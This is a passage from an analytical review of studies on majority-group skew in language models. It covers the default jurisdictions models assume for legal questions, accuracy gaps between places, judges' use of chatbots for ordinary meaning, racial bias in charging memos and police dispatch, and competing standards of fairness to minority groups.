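To find out which country's law models assume, Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They put each one to four American and three Chinese models, in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual reader then labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules they used. When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the replies in English used American rules and 53.3% of the replies in Chinese used China's. The table gives the results for all seven models together:

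| Type of answer | No added instructions | Told to be direct and concise | Told to give only one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules, question in English | 24% | 25% | 75% |
| Chinese rules, question in Chinese | 51% | 45% | 53% |

Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. The American default in English is therefore weak until something makes the model answer for one country, while the Chinese default is strong from the start.

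Suppose a woman who has moved from Chengdu to Ohio loses her job and asks a chatbot in Chinese, the language she knows best, about unemployment insurance. If her question resembled the test prompts and the chatbot had no added instructions, she would get China's rules about half the time and American rules about 1% of the time. If she asked in English, she would get China's rules only about 4% of the time. Defaulting to China's rules would suit someone living in Chengdu. An English speaker in Nairobi would usually get American rules from a model that must give one answer.

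In the case of the woman in Ohio, the relevant dominant group is probably people in mainland China, who write most of the Chinese text about institutions. Wang and Suresh suggest this explanation but did not examine any training data. English dominates the training text of most models, but that can't explain her wrong answer, because an American default would have given her the right law. The sample prompts they print are in simplified characters, which people in Taiwan and Hong Kong don't normally use, so a question from Taipei in traditional characters might produce a different default.

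This seems to conflict with Mor-Lan and colleagues' finding that about half of answers to non-English questions included the American answer. Part of the difference arises because Wang and Suresh put answers that covered several countries in a separate category.

The percentages are probably higher than they would be in real conversations. People who ask for legal help often mention a city, a currency or a government office, and the test removed all such clues. Wang and Suresh also used a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 lean towards one country into about 98/2. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because all seven models leaned the same way but by different amounts. Across the three sets of instructions, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

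### Accuracy from place to place

Naming the right place doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In 2024 Matthew Dahl and colleagues found that chatbots frequently invented facts about American case law, and that their knowledge varied between regional federal courts. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to three countries in *Place Matters*. They took 100 problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice, such as a landlord who hasn't returned a deposit after 45 days, and removed any sign of where they happened. They told three leading models of late 2024 that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked for the relevant law and a summary of it. Two lawyers looked up the laws and checked the summaries.

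| Place | Any error | Major error | Number of different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

The second column includes small errors, such as citing the wrong subsection. The major errors matter more to someone with a legal problem, and they were nearly twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions have more text online about their laws. The Australian results fit this. Answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole country, had errors 39% of the time. Those that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state of about 8 million people, always had errors. But population can't explain why London did worse than Los Angeles, because England and Wales have about 60 million people and California has 39 million. The unusually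 large supply of American legal text is a better explanation. Another possible explanation is that California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which gives a model fewer statutes to confuse, but then London should have done worst.

The choice of problems may have favoured Los Angeles too. Most of the forum's users are American, and Californian law may have clearer answers to the kinds of disputes Americans have. Nobody has tested the explanations by comparing these error rates with how often each law appears in the training text.

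*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany a parent may have to consent before or after the purchase. In the simplest task, the model answers a multiple-choice question about one named jurisdiction. In the hardest, it has to match each of the three jurisdictions to the right conclusion from a pool.

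| Model | China | California | Germany | All three matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 71.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 94.8% | 89.6% | 57.1% | 12.1% |

The leading models now show almost no gap between places on the simple questions, but the gap is still large for the small Qwen model, which someone might run on a laptop or choose for a cheap product.

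The way the researchers selected questions partly explains the high scores. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited consistent sources. This filter removed questions that leading models find difficult, and if models struggle more with German law than with Californian law, it removed more of the German questions. The test is therefore good evidence that leading models know a lot of law in all three places, but weak evidence that they know it equally well.

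The low matching scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 matched China's conclusion correctly 47.6% of the time, California's 46.6% and Germany's 50.7%, and got all three right 43.7% of the time. If these figures cover the same questions, it got all three wrong in at least 42% of cases. A model that confused German with Californian law would normally still get China right. GPT-5.6 also answers almost perfectly about each place separately, so this looks more like a problem with the answer format or the scoring than confusion between legal systems. Claude's 86.9% may be a better guide to how well leading models distinguish between legal systems.

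The models' citations were worse than their answers. For the simple questions, the four leading models scored between 46% and 61% on a measure that combines the share of their citations that were correct with the share of the correct sources that they cited. People without a lawyer need the correct statute to persuade a landlord or a judge.

Repeating a question can help identify errors. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that answers were much less likely to contain mistakes when the model repeated them word for word more often. Their test covered large cities in three rich, English-speaking countries, and *CrossLex* covers three of the world's largest economies. Error rates for a country such as Samoa could be much higher.

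### Whose "ordinary meaning" a model gives

Legal disputes often depend on the meaning of a common word. Many American judges are textualists, who interpret a law or contract according to what its words would mean to an ordinary reader. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested that chatbots could help find that meaning. He did so in a concurrence, a separate opinion that doesn't decide the case. The case concerned whether a man's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline.

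*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes Newsom's reasons for consulting language models about ordinary meaning, then rejects those reasons. Newsom argued that models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, including advertisements and online chatter, that they can distinguish a word's senses by context, and that anyone can use them. He also thought they were probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, since a judge can look through several dictionaries for a convenient definition. He proposed them as one tool among several. In a later case, about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, he asked three models for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". Their definitions consistently required tangible force.

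There is a good argument that minorities could benefit from a tool that draws on everyone's writing to interpret words. Judges and dictionary editors usually decide what words mean. A judge is one highly educated person, and dictionary editors are a small group, so such a tool might correct for their backgrounds.

Older models, at least, often change their verdict when a legal question is reworded. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and worded each question in nine ways. Some changes were small, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". The models gave the same verdict under every wording in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict under at least eight wordings in about half of the disputes.

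Some of the wordings contained double negatives, which people also find confusing. The human survey used for comparison had only one wording, so we don't know how consistent people would have been. But when Purushothama and colleagues left out the four most troublesome wordings, the models still gave conflicting answers in two thirds of cases.

The researchers also compared the models' answers with the majority view among about 30 Americans per dispute. GPT-4 at its best predicted the majority 83% of the time, even though the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, which leaks through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover under a policy for escaping water, but only 17% of people did.

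Unstable answers make manipulation easier. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) showed in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that very subtle changes to a judge's prompt could reverse a chatbot's answer. A lawyer could try twenty prompts and show the court the one that gave the most favorable answer, much as a judge can pick the dictionary that supports a preferred reading.

Even a stable answer might reflect the wrong people's usage. The survey participants were all native English speakers in the United States, so a model could match them perfectly and still misread a contract between two Nigerian traders. A British judge asking about a ban on parking on the "pavement" would need the British meaning, the footpath beside the road, but many Americans use the word for the road surface. Nayeem and Rafiei found that GPT-4o often answered in American English even when the prompt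 asked for British. Textualists also usually want to know what a law's words meant when it was passed, but most web text is much more recent than most statutes.

Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, whom Pruss and Allen cite, also object that too little is known about the training data to treat it as a sample of ordinary speech, and that ratings by non-native speakers may affect the answers in unpredictable ways. The objection is fair if ordinary meaning is what native speakers understand by the words. But non-native speakers have to obey the law too, and their influence does not obviously make a model a worse guide to how the public understands the law.

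Pruss and Allen's argument would apply even to a model that predicted the public's reading perfectly. Their example is *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which the US Supreme Court decided whether a 1964 ban on discrimination because of "sex" protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Alito, who dissented, argued that hardly any American in 1964 would have thought so. The majority held that it does, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men treats him differently from a woman who is attracted to men. Both sides claimed to follow the ordinary meaning. A perfect poll of the public in 1964 would very probably have favoured Alito's reading, and a court that followed it would have ruled against the employees.

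Whether a model should follow the majority's reading of a legal text depends on what ordinary meaning is. If it is a fact about how most people read the text, a model should follow the majority, and one that did so accurately would be working correctly. Textualists can reasonably defend this view on the grounds that people need to be able to know what the law requires of them. If ordinary meaning is instead a judgment about how a reasonable person ought to read the text, as Pruss and Allen believe, a judge can't delegate the decision to a model or a survey, because someone must still decide which context matters.

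Waldon and colleagues propose that judges use chatbots to find arguments they had overlooked, rather than to learn what a term means. This would make the majority's usage less decisive, provided the chatbot can produce good arguments for the less popular reading.

### Dissents and minority legal orders

A dissent is a judge's written disagreement with the court's decision. It isn't the law, so it's fine for a chatbot to leave it out when a tenant asks about her rights. For a lawyer planning an appeal or a student writing about civil rights, the omission could be serious, because some dissents later become law. In 1896 Justice Harlan was the only member of the Supreme Court to vote against racial segregation on trains, and the Court eventually abandoned the majority's view.

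Accuracy tests aren't designed to detect this kind of omission. *CrossLex* deliberately includes only questions with one legally defensible answer. A 2024 study by Bignotti and Camassa is more relevant. According to Wang and Suresh, it found that GPT-4 could systematically favour particular constitutional interpretations in complex cases over the range of competing positions. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and favouring one interpretation isn't the same as favouring the majority's. A better test would be to ask a model for the strongest case for the losing side in decisions where judges disagreed, and have lawyers compare its answer with the dissent.

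Where indigenous, customary or religious law applies, naming the country may not be enough to identify the right rules. In India, inheritance law varies by religious community. A Hindu man's sons and daughters generally inherit equal shares if he leaves no will, while under the Muslim law that Indian courts apply, a son usually gets twice a daughter's share. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so a model that assumed Hindu law would be right for most users but wrong for a Muslim family. In the United States, the courts of the Navajo Nation apply Navajo customary law as well as written codes, so a parent there who tells a chatbot only that she lives in Arizona hasn't given it enough information to identify the law that governs her custody dispute.

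None of the legal tests described here can show how often models make this mistake, because none had a proper place for an answer based on customary law. Wang and Suresh labelled answers by country or region, Curran and colleagues checked summaries against written provisions, and *CrossLex* draws on official sources from three governments.

Models may give poor answers about law that doesn't come from the state. In the comparison of three cities, 88.5% of the models' references were to statutes, codes or regulations. Customary rules often depend on oral tradition and the testimony of elders, so a model may have little text to learn from, and a search tool may find nothing. When outsiders have written most of the available text about a community's law, the model could also learn their interpretation instead of the community's. Religious law is a partial exception, because Islamic and Jewish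 law both have huge written literatures. The harder task there may be identifying which school or court the user follows.

### Suspects, callers and defendants

Skew can do more damage when a model's output influences whether someone is charged with a crime. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) looked for racial bias in the memos that prosecutors use to decide on charges. They took 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences and changed the suspect's stated race and name. They also made a flawed version of each report, for example by adding an unconstitutional search. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, wrote about 144,000 memos, each with a score for how strongly it recommended charges.

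Race made no significant difference. The estimated score was 0.45 points higher for White suspects on a scale from 0 to 100, and the study was large enough to detect a gap of about 1 to 2.5 points. But nearly all the average scores were above 50, the point at which the model leaned towards prosecution. These are the averages that the researchers' statistical model implies:

| User and prompt | Ordinary report | Report with a severe flaw |
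|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer, detailed prompt | 74 | 39 |
| Prosecutor, detailed prompt | 80 | 49 |
| Defence lawyer, short prompt | 85 | 70 |
| Prosecutor, short prompt | 88 | 60 |

Less severe flaws lowered the score by only about 4 to 6 points with the detailed defence prompt. One memo predicted cocaine possession charges even though it stated that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

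The high scores for ordinary reports are less convincing evidence of a skew than the model's weak response to serious legal flaws. All the reports involved an arrest, and the study did not compare the scores with what real prosecutors decided in the same cases. The defence prompts asked what the prosecutor would probably do, so a high score there may be a realistic prediction. The short prompts used a scale of 0 to 10 and the detailed ones a scale of 0 to 100, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

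Pulvino and colleagues suspect that the training text is responsible. Police reports and charging documents are written from the state's side, and cases that prosecutors drop leave little public text. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, this kind of dominance does not depend on the size of any ethnic group.

A tool that treats every suspect alike would pass a counterfactual audit but can still widen a racial gap. Suppose police arrest 200 of every 10,000 people in one group and 100 of every 10,000 in another, and prosecutors charge 60% of those arrested, or 120 people in the first group and 60 in the second. If a tool raises the charging rate to 70% for everyone, those numbers become 140 and 70, and the gap grows from 60 people to 70.

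Race and religion affected the answers in a test of police dispatch. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, had 11 models assign one of five priority levels to 15 invented emergency calls, in English and Chinese. Each call had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man. For violent incidents in progress, the detail moved the priority by an average of 0.015 levels. For ambiguous calls, the average was 0.207 levels, and all shifts of half a level or more occurred in these calls.

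The shifts did not follow a single stereotype. These are some of the English results:

| Call | Detail | Change in priority |
|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a bag at a subway station | He appears to be Muslim | +0.39 |
| A man stands near a monument for half an hour | He appears to be Muslim | −0.23 |
| An aggressive drunk man outside a bar | He is Black | +0.12 |
| A man follows the caller home at night | He is Black | −0.22 |
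| Someone follows the caller home at night | The victim is a woman, not a man | +0.27 |

When a suspect's description lowers a call's priority, the man near the monument may be glad that no police arrive, but a caller who was followed home could be in danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 produced most of the effect in the monument case, perhaps because post-training had made them less likely to prioritize calls that seem prejudiced.

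To test the effect of race, Guey and colleagues compared "a Black man" with no description, but they did not include a version with "a White man". Some of the shift could therefore come from describing the suspect at all, just as adding any line of text changed many of the ratings in the hospital triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues.

The bias may also be concentrated in ambiguous calls partly because the models ran at a temperature of zero, so they always gave the most likely level. If a model is split 51 to 49 between two levels, a detail that shifts two points of probability changes the answer, but the same detail has no visible effect when the split is 99 to 1. A model could therefore be equally sensitive to race in every call and still show bias only in the ambiguous ones. The result is the same for the people involved, and a dispatcher would most want advice on ambiguous calls.

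The average gender effect was about twice as large when the call was in Chinese as when it was in English, while the race effect was about twice as large in English. An audit in only one language could underestimate one of the two effects.

Both studies stated the person's race outright, and developers may have worked hardest to neutralize that cue. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues instead gave several models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the writers as defendants. The models were more likely to convict writers who used African American English and to sentence them to death, although the prompts never mentioned race. A real court would consider more than a few lines of text, so the results are stronger evidence of a stereotype than of likely verdicts. Guey and colleagues say the caller's way of speaking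 is probably a source of bias in dispatch, but they did not vary it in their audit.

Lawyers could also use models as simulated jurors, to see how different kinds of people might react to an argument. Research on simulated survey answers gives reasons for caution. Pruss and Allen cite a study in which models portrayed racial minorities as more alike than White Americans, and Occhipinti and colleagues found that post-trained models matched Black raters worse when they added profiles to the prompts. A lawyer who relied on such a simulation might conclude that all Black jurors would vote the same way and try to keep them off the jury, which American law forbids.

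A simulated jury can also hide disagreement. Serious criminal convictions in the United States require a unanimous jury, usually of 12 people. If 10% of the public would acquit a defendant, the chance that 12 randomly chosen jurors would all start out in favour of conviction is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A model that always gives the most likely verdict would convict every time, so a lawyer using it to simulate a jury would not learn that most juries would start with at least one juror who favoured acquittal.

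### Use in courts, public agencies and everyday advice

All of these results come from tests. The evidence on real use mostly shows that people have adopted the tools, not how the tools affect different groups. Waldon and colleagues list judges who have used chatbots to interpret the law in Colombia, India, Pakistan and the United States, and for other judicial work in Argentina, Peru, Mexico, the Netherlands and Britain. The list does not show whether the chatbots' answers were skewed or whether they changed the judges' decisions.

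Some American prosecutors' offices already report using AI to draft charging documents and analyse evidence, according to Pulvino and colleagues. One company advertises that its product cuts a day of work to an hour. Prosecutors can correct a bad draft, but one with hundreds of open cases may not look for a flaw that the draft doesn't mention. Pulvino and colleagues also cite research in which judges changed their sentencing in response to an algorithm's risk scores, so a draft memo could plausibly influence a prosecutor, although nobody in their experiment read the memos and made a decision.

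Some emergency call centres use AI to sort non-emergency calls, according to a 2025 report by a US government agency that Guey and colleagues cite. Those calls probably include many ambiguous ones, such as reports of someone loitering near a shop. Staff shortages make wider use likely; a survey of 774 centres found that a quarter of dispatcher posts were vacant between 2019 and 2022. But the AI systems that call centres use may be quite different from the general-purpose models in the audit.

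Legal advice is the area where a failure seen in tests has also appeared in real use. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report of Canadian accountants correcting chatbot advice that had applied American tax rules, and a guide to British employment disputes that warns of the same mistake. These accounts are anecdotal and don't show how common the error is, and they come from people who knew enough to recognize it. A Canadian accountant will notice a reference to the Internal Revenue Service, but a newcomer from Chengdu who asks in Chinese about her first Canadian tax return may get China's rules and may not yet know enough about Canada's system to realize the answer is wrong.

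## What fairness to minority communities requires

A skewed answer can still be fair, so anyone who calls one unfair has to say what the affected people lost and what a fair answer would have looked like.

### Three kinds of harm

According to *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), Solon Barocas and colleagues distinguished allocative harm from representational harm in 2017. Allocative harm includes losing a job or a loan. Representational harm affects what people believe about a group, and so its standing in society. An image search for "doctor" that returned mostly men would be an example of representational harm.

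Researchers disagree about whether representational harm lies in the text or in its effects. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) counts any negative or stereotyped portrayal of someone based on their identity as representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines the harm as the real-world effect of a system's output. On this definition, a stereotyped story does no harm if nobody reads it, so an audit that only examines stories can't establish harm.

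The philosopher Miranda Fricker described a third kind, epistemic injustice, which wrongs people as sources of knowledge. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed apply her two versions to language models in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024). Testimonial injustice occurs when people disbelieve a speaker because of prejudice against the speaker's identity. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of someone's experience. For example, sexual harassment had no common name until the 1970s, so a woman who left a job because of it had trouble explaining what had happened to her.

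For narratives, one test case is a 2023 study, cited by Kay and colleagues, in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, the model gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. This could be representational harm if Turkish readers come to believe that fewer people died. It isn't obviously allocative harm, since nobody directly receives less of anything. Kay and colleagues call it epistemic injustice because a low figure discredits those who say more people died. But their argument depends on the low figure being wrong, and a difference between two languages doesn't show which number is right.

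A medical example fits allocative harm better. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* gave models ambiguous cases that differed only in the patient's background. The models diagnosed anorexia in 25.4% of White patients, 15.6% of Black patients and 7.4% of Latino patients. They diagnosed depression in 71% of Latino patients and 24.8% of White patients. A patient with anorexia who gets the wrong diagnosis may miss treatment for a disease that can kill. Testimonial injustice better describes another result. In Levartovsky and colleagues' study of digestive complaints, the odds that models would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.5 times as high for Black transgender women as for the comparison group. A doctor who then treats the pain as psychological gives less weight to the patient's own account.

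In law, one output could do all three kinds of harm. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more likely to convict people who wrote in African American English. That portrays its speakers as criminals, and they would lose their liberty if a court relied on it. It would also be testimonial injustice if the model gave their evidence less weight, but the study is weaker support for this because its texts weren't evidence. A Navajo parent whose custody claim rests on duties between clan relatives could face hermeneutical injustice if the chatbot can discuss custody only in terms of Arizona law.

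*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) uses "testimonial injustice" more loosely than Fricker does, applying it when models mistranslate people who write in non-dominant languages. Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and a mistranslation caused by a shortage of text needn't involve any. Such a mistranslation can still keep people from being understood, but the remedy is better translation.

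### Four standards that disagree

Fairness could mean that a model's outputs match each group's share of the population, match the true rates of whatever they describe, give every group equally good answers, or show the range of reasonable views. Critics often rely on one of these standards without saying which.

Suppose a medical teacher asks a language model to describe 100 American patients with sarcoidosis. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that Black people are about 14% of the population but around 37.6% of adults with the disease in American studies. The paper tested a post-trained version of OLMo 7B, and 69% of the patients the model generated were Black.

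| Standard | Black patients out of 100 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 14 | Every resident counts equally |
| True rates | 38 | The set should show who has the disease |
| Equally good answers | 20 | Students should practise equally on each of five racial groups |
| Range of reasonable views | No fixed number | Teachers disagree about whether a case should state race at all |

The figure of 20 applies only if students' ability to recognize the disease in a group depends on how many examples from that group they see. Otherwise, the third standard requires only that every case be equally accurate.

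The first three standards all imply that 69 is too many. But 25 Black patients would be too many by population and for equal practice, and too few by true rates, so two critics with correct figures could accuse the same model of opposite biases. The choice of standard should depend on the purpose. True rates suit a set that claims to be typical, while equal numbers suit practice in recognizing the disease. True rates are also hard to establish, because medical records miss people whose doctors failed to diagnose them.

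Fairness is harder to define for fictional characters because there is no true answer to match. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to create an American CEO 30 times each. Women made up between 77% and 100% of each model's characters, compared with 33.0% of actual chief executives and 49.8% of residents. Zheng and colleagues argue that the characters should match the resident population, because copying the workforce would reproduce whatever discrimination shaped it. They accept matching the workforce only when there is a separate reason to do so, such as simulating a real labour market.

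They also tested how much the choice of standard matters, using 51,840 outputs about six roles in 12 places. They scored how far a model's characters differed from the population on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models averaged between 0.51 and 0.61. When they replaced population shares with equal shares for every category, the score for a typical combination of role and place changed by about 0.3. These changes went in both directions and partly cancelled out in the averages. The main results come from prompts that required the model to state each character's race, religion and sexual orientation, which few users would ask for.

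### A group that is 1% of the population

Proportional shares do little for a very small group. In a 300-word history of a country, 1% is three words. If a model generates 100 patients at random, each with a 1% chance of belonging to the group, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A user would need 299 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one member of the group. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would cut the group's share from 1% to about 0.01%.

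The standard works even less well for information. A Hmong woman needs to know as much about her cancer risk as anyone else, however few Hmong people there are. A model that gave every member of a 1% group a wrong answer would lose only one percentage point of average accuracy, so its developer might not notice.

Giving every group an equal share creates the opposite problem. If a group that is 1% of the population gets half the characters, each of its members counts 99 times as much as anyone else. Zheng and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the choice of categories, because splitting a group in two gives its members a larger total share.

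Requiring a minimum number from each group can leave the majority underrepresented when there are many groups. If each of China's 55 recognized minorities had to appear at least once among 100 patients, at most 45 could be Han, although Han people make up more than nine tenths of the population. Anyone setting a minimum must also decide which groups it covers and whose share shrinks to make room.

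It seems better to use different standards for different requests. When a user asks for many characters without specifying their backgrounds, it is reasonable to match population shares approximately. When a user asks about a small group, or belongs to one and needs advice, the answer should be as good as those other users get. Most members of a small group would gain more from equally good answers than from appearing in 1% of stories.

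### The argument for unfairness and three objections

The argument that majority dominance is unfair can be stated in five premises:

1. Models give members of some minority groups worse answers or worse portrayals.
2. No relevant difference between the groups justifies this.
3. The answers affect important things, such as health, legal rights and reputation.
4. Someone could reduce the disadvantage at an acceptable cost.
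5. It is unfair to leave people with an important, unjustified disadvantage that someone could reduce at an acceptable cost.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly strong for people whose country's law is scarce in the training text, but weak for Black patients who ask current models about pain. The third premise is plausible, but few studies have followed real users. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second and fourth premises.

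Language models often do more than mirror their training text, which weakens the objection that their unfairness belongs to society. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared a small clinical model with the hospital notes used to train it. It found that 65.6% of the model's significant associations contradicted the notes, as did 80% of those for Black patients. (ClinicalBERT was built on a model trained on other text, which could account for some of this.) Post-training can also change a model far more than its text would suggest. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after post-training and found that it increased the advantage the models gave Black job candidates about fivefold.

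A model that accurately reflects its training data can still do harm. In the Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation's *Expert Q&A*, the law professor Nicholson Price describes a cycle in which biased care produces biased records, a model learns from them, and its recommendations lead to more biased care. Patients who have had bad experiences may also stay out of research, which makes the next dataset less representative. The objection that models only mirror society is right that developers didn't create most of the prejudice in their data. It also holds for some requests. If a historian asks how 1950s newspapers described Black Americans, the model should reproduce the prejudice accurately.

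The majority-service objection holds that a general tool with a limited budget should do the most good overall by serving the largest groups first. Suppose 90% of users speak one language and get correct answers 90% of the time, while 10% speak another and get them 60% of the time. Average accuracy is 87%. The developer can afford to raise accuracy by either 2 points for the majority or 15 points for the minority. The first choice raises the average to 88.8% and the second to 88.5%, so a developer who looks only at the average would choose the 2-point gain for the majority over the 15-point gain for the minority.

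Mor (2025), in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, cites the researcher Monojit Choudhury's proposal to minimize the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. Taken literally, that goal could be met by making the good answers worse. Raising the lowest accuracy avoids this problem and is close to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged.

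Reducing bias may not require giving up accuracy. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. With basic prompts, there were ten significant differences in accuracy by race or sex. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, there were none, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Black patients had four of the ten significant deficits among the four racial groups, but a count that high would occur about 22% of the time if the deficits fell on the groups at random.

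The objection remains strong where improvement requires substantial resources. There are about 7,000 languages, and no developer can be expected to make a chatbot equally good in all of them. The objection is much weaker against easy measures, such as asking users which country they live in.

The third objection is that correction replaces truth with policy. The best-known example is the images of racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give several more in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Claude said that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of China's last emperor. They also found that telling a model to be unbiased could turn right answers into wrong ones. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were over-represented in an occupation, then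 deny it after the instruction.

They reply by separating questions of fact from questions of value. A correction should never change the answer to a factual question, whichever group that answer favours. For a question of value, such as who deserves extra help, there may be no neutral answer, and an uncorrected model reflects the values of its training text and raters. Many requests, such as one for a story about an unnamed doctor, fall between the two. For these, Wang, Phan and colleagues recommend giving users several options, as Google Translate did when it offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. This answers the objection in principle, but blanket instructions to be fair are still a bad idea, and developers still have to defend the values they choose.

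### When different treatment is right

Real differences in disease risk can justify different advice. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues cite type 2 diabetes rates of 12.6% for Indian and Pakistani Americans, 7.6% for non-Hispanic White Americans and 4.3% for Chinese Americans. Suppose one patient from each group reports the same symptoms, which are three times as common in people with diabetes as in people without it. The probability of diabetes is then about 30% for the Indian American, 20% for the White American and 12% for the Chinese American. If a blood test is worthwhile above 15%, a good model would recommend it only to the first two, and a counterfactual audit would record this difference as bias.

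Group rates matter less when there is better information about the individual. Once the blood test is back, the patient's ancestry adds little. Using group rates also requires that the difference in risk is real and that the models' behaviour follows it. In the eating disorder study, the models diagnosed anorexia in 17.5% of women and 29.8% of men, although women are much more likely to have it. Actual risk therefore can't be the main explanation for how these models used the patient's identity, though someone might defend the racial differences by arguing that anorexia is more common in some groups.

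Law also requires different treatment at times. A synagogue can restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, and an American shop that bans headwear can refuse a baseball cap more easily than a hijab. Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which called for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. They used two scores:

difference awareness = A ÷ D

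contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + W)

Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction between groups that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus the times the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. A model that correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions calling for a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes 300 times, scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 0.67 on contextual awareness. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these two measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

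Models may contain information about group differences but fail to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models default to equal treatment because it is an easy shortcut. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, determine whether a group difference mattered before answering. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But a method can raise that score just by making a model more likely to distinguish between groups, and Wang, Phan and colleagues had found that prompts of that kind lowered contextual awareness.

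Zhang and colleagues also used only the questions of value. One is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or White management analysts, and the approved answer is Black. An opponent of affirmative action would disagree, so the score partly measures agreement with the people who wrote the test.

### Models that favour minority identities

Several recent hiring audits found that models favoured groups that employers have usually disadvantaged. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or White name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured the White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models favoured the Black names by up to 3.01 points or showed no significant difference. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant preference by race or gender. The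 evidence for a reversal since 2023 is limited because only one of the models was that old.

Wang, Shen and Thaler stated candidates' identities explicitly and covered 177 occupations. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage of 14.46% for women.

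The pretrained models had hardly responded to anything in the applications. Post-training increased the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, but it also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the advantage grew by only about 13% to 53%. The penalty for disability grew by 152%, so it shrank relative to qualifications.

Disabled people may have gained less because developers gave them less attention. In the safety portion of OLMo 3's post-training examples, text supporting the equal standing of disabled people was 40% less common than similar text about race. Wang, Shen and Thaler didn't retrain the model with more text supporting disabled people, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, correction can reproduce the problem it was meant to solve, because the groups that the post-training text supports most often benefit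 most.

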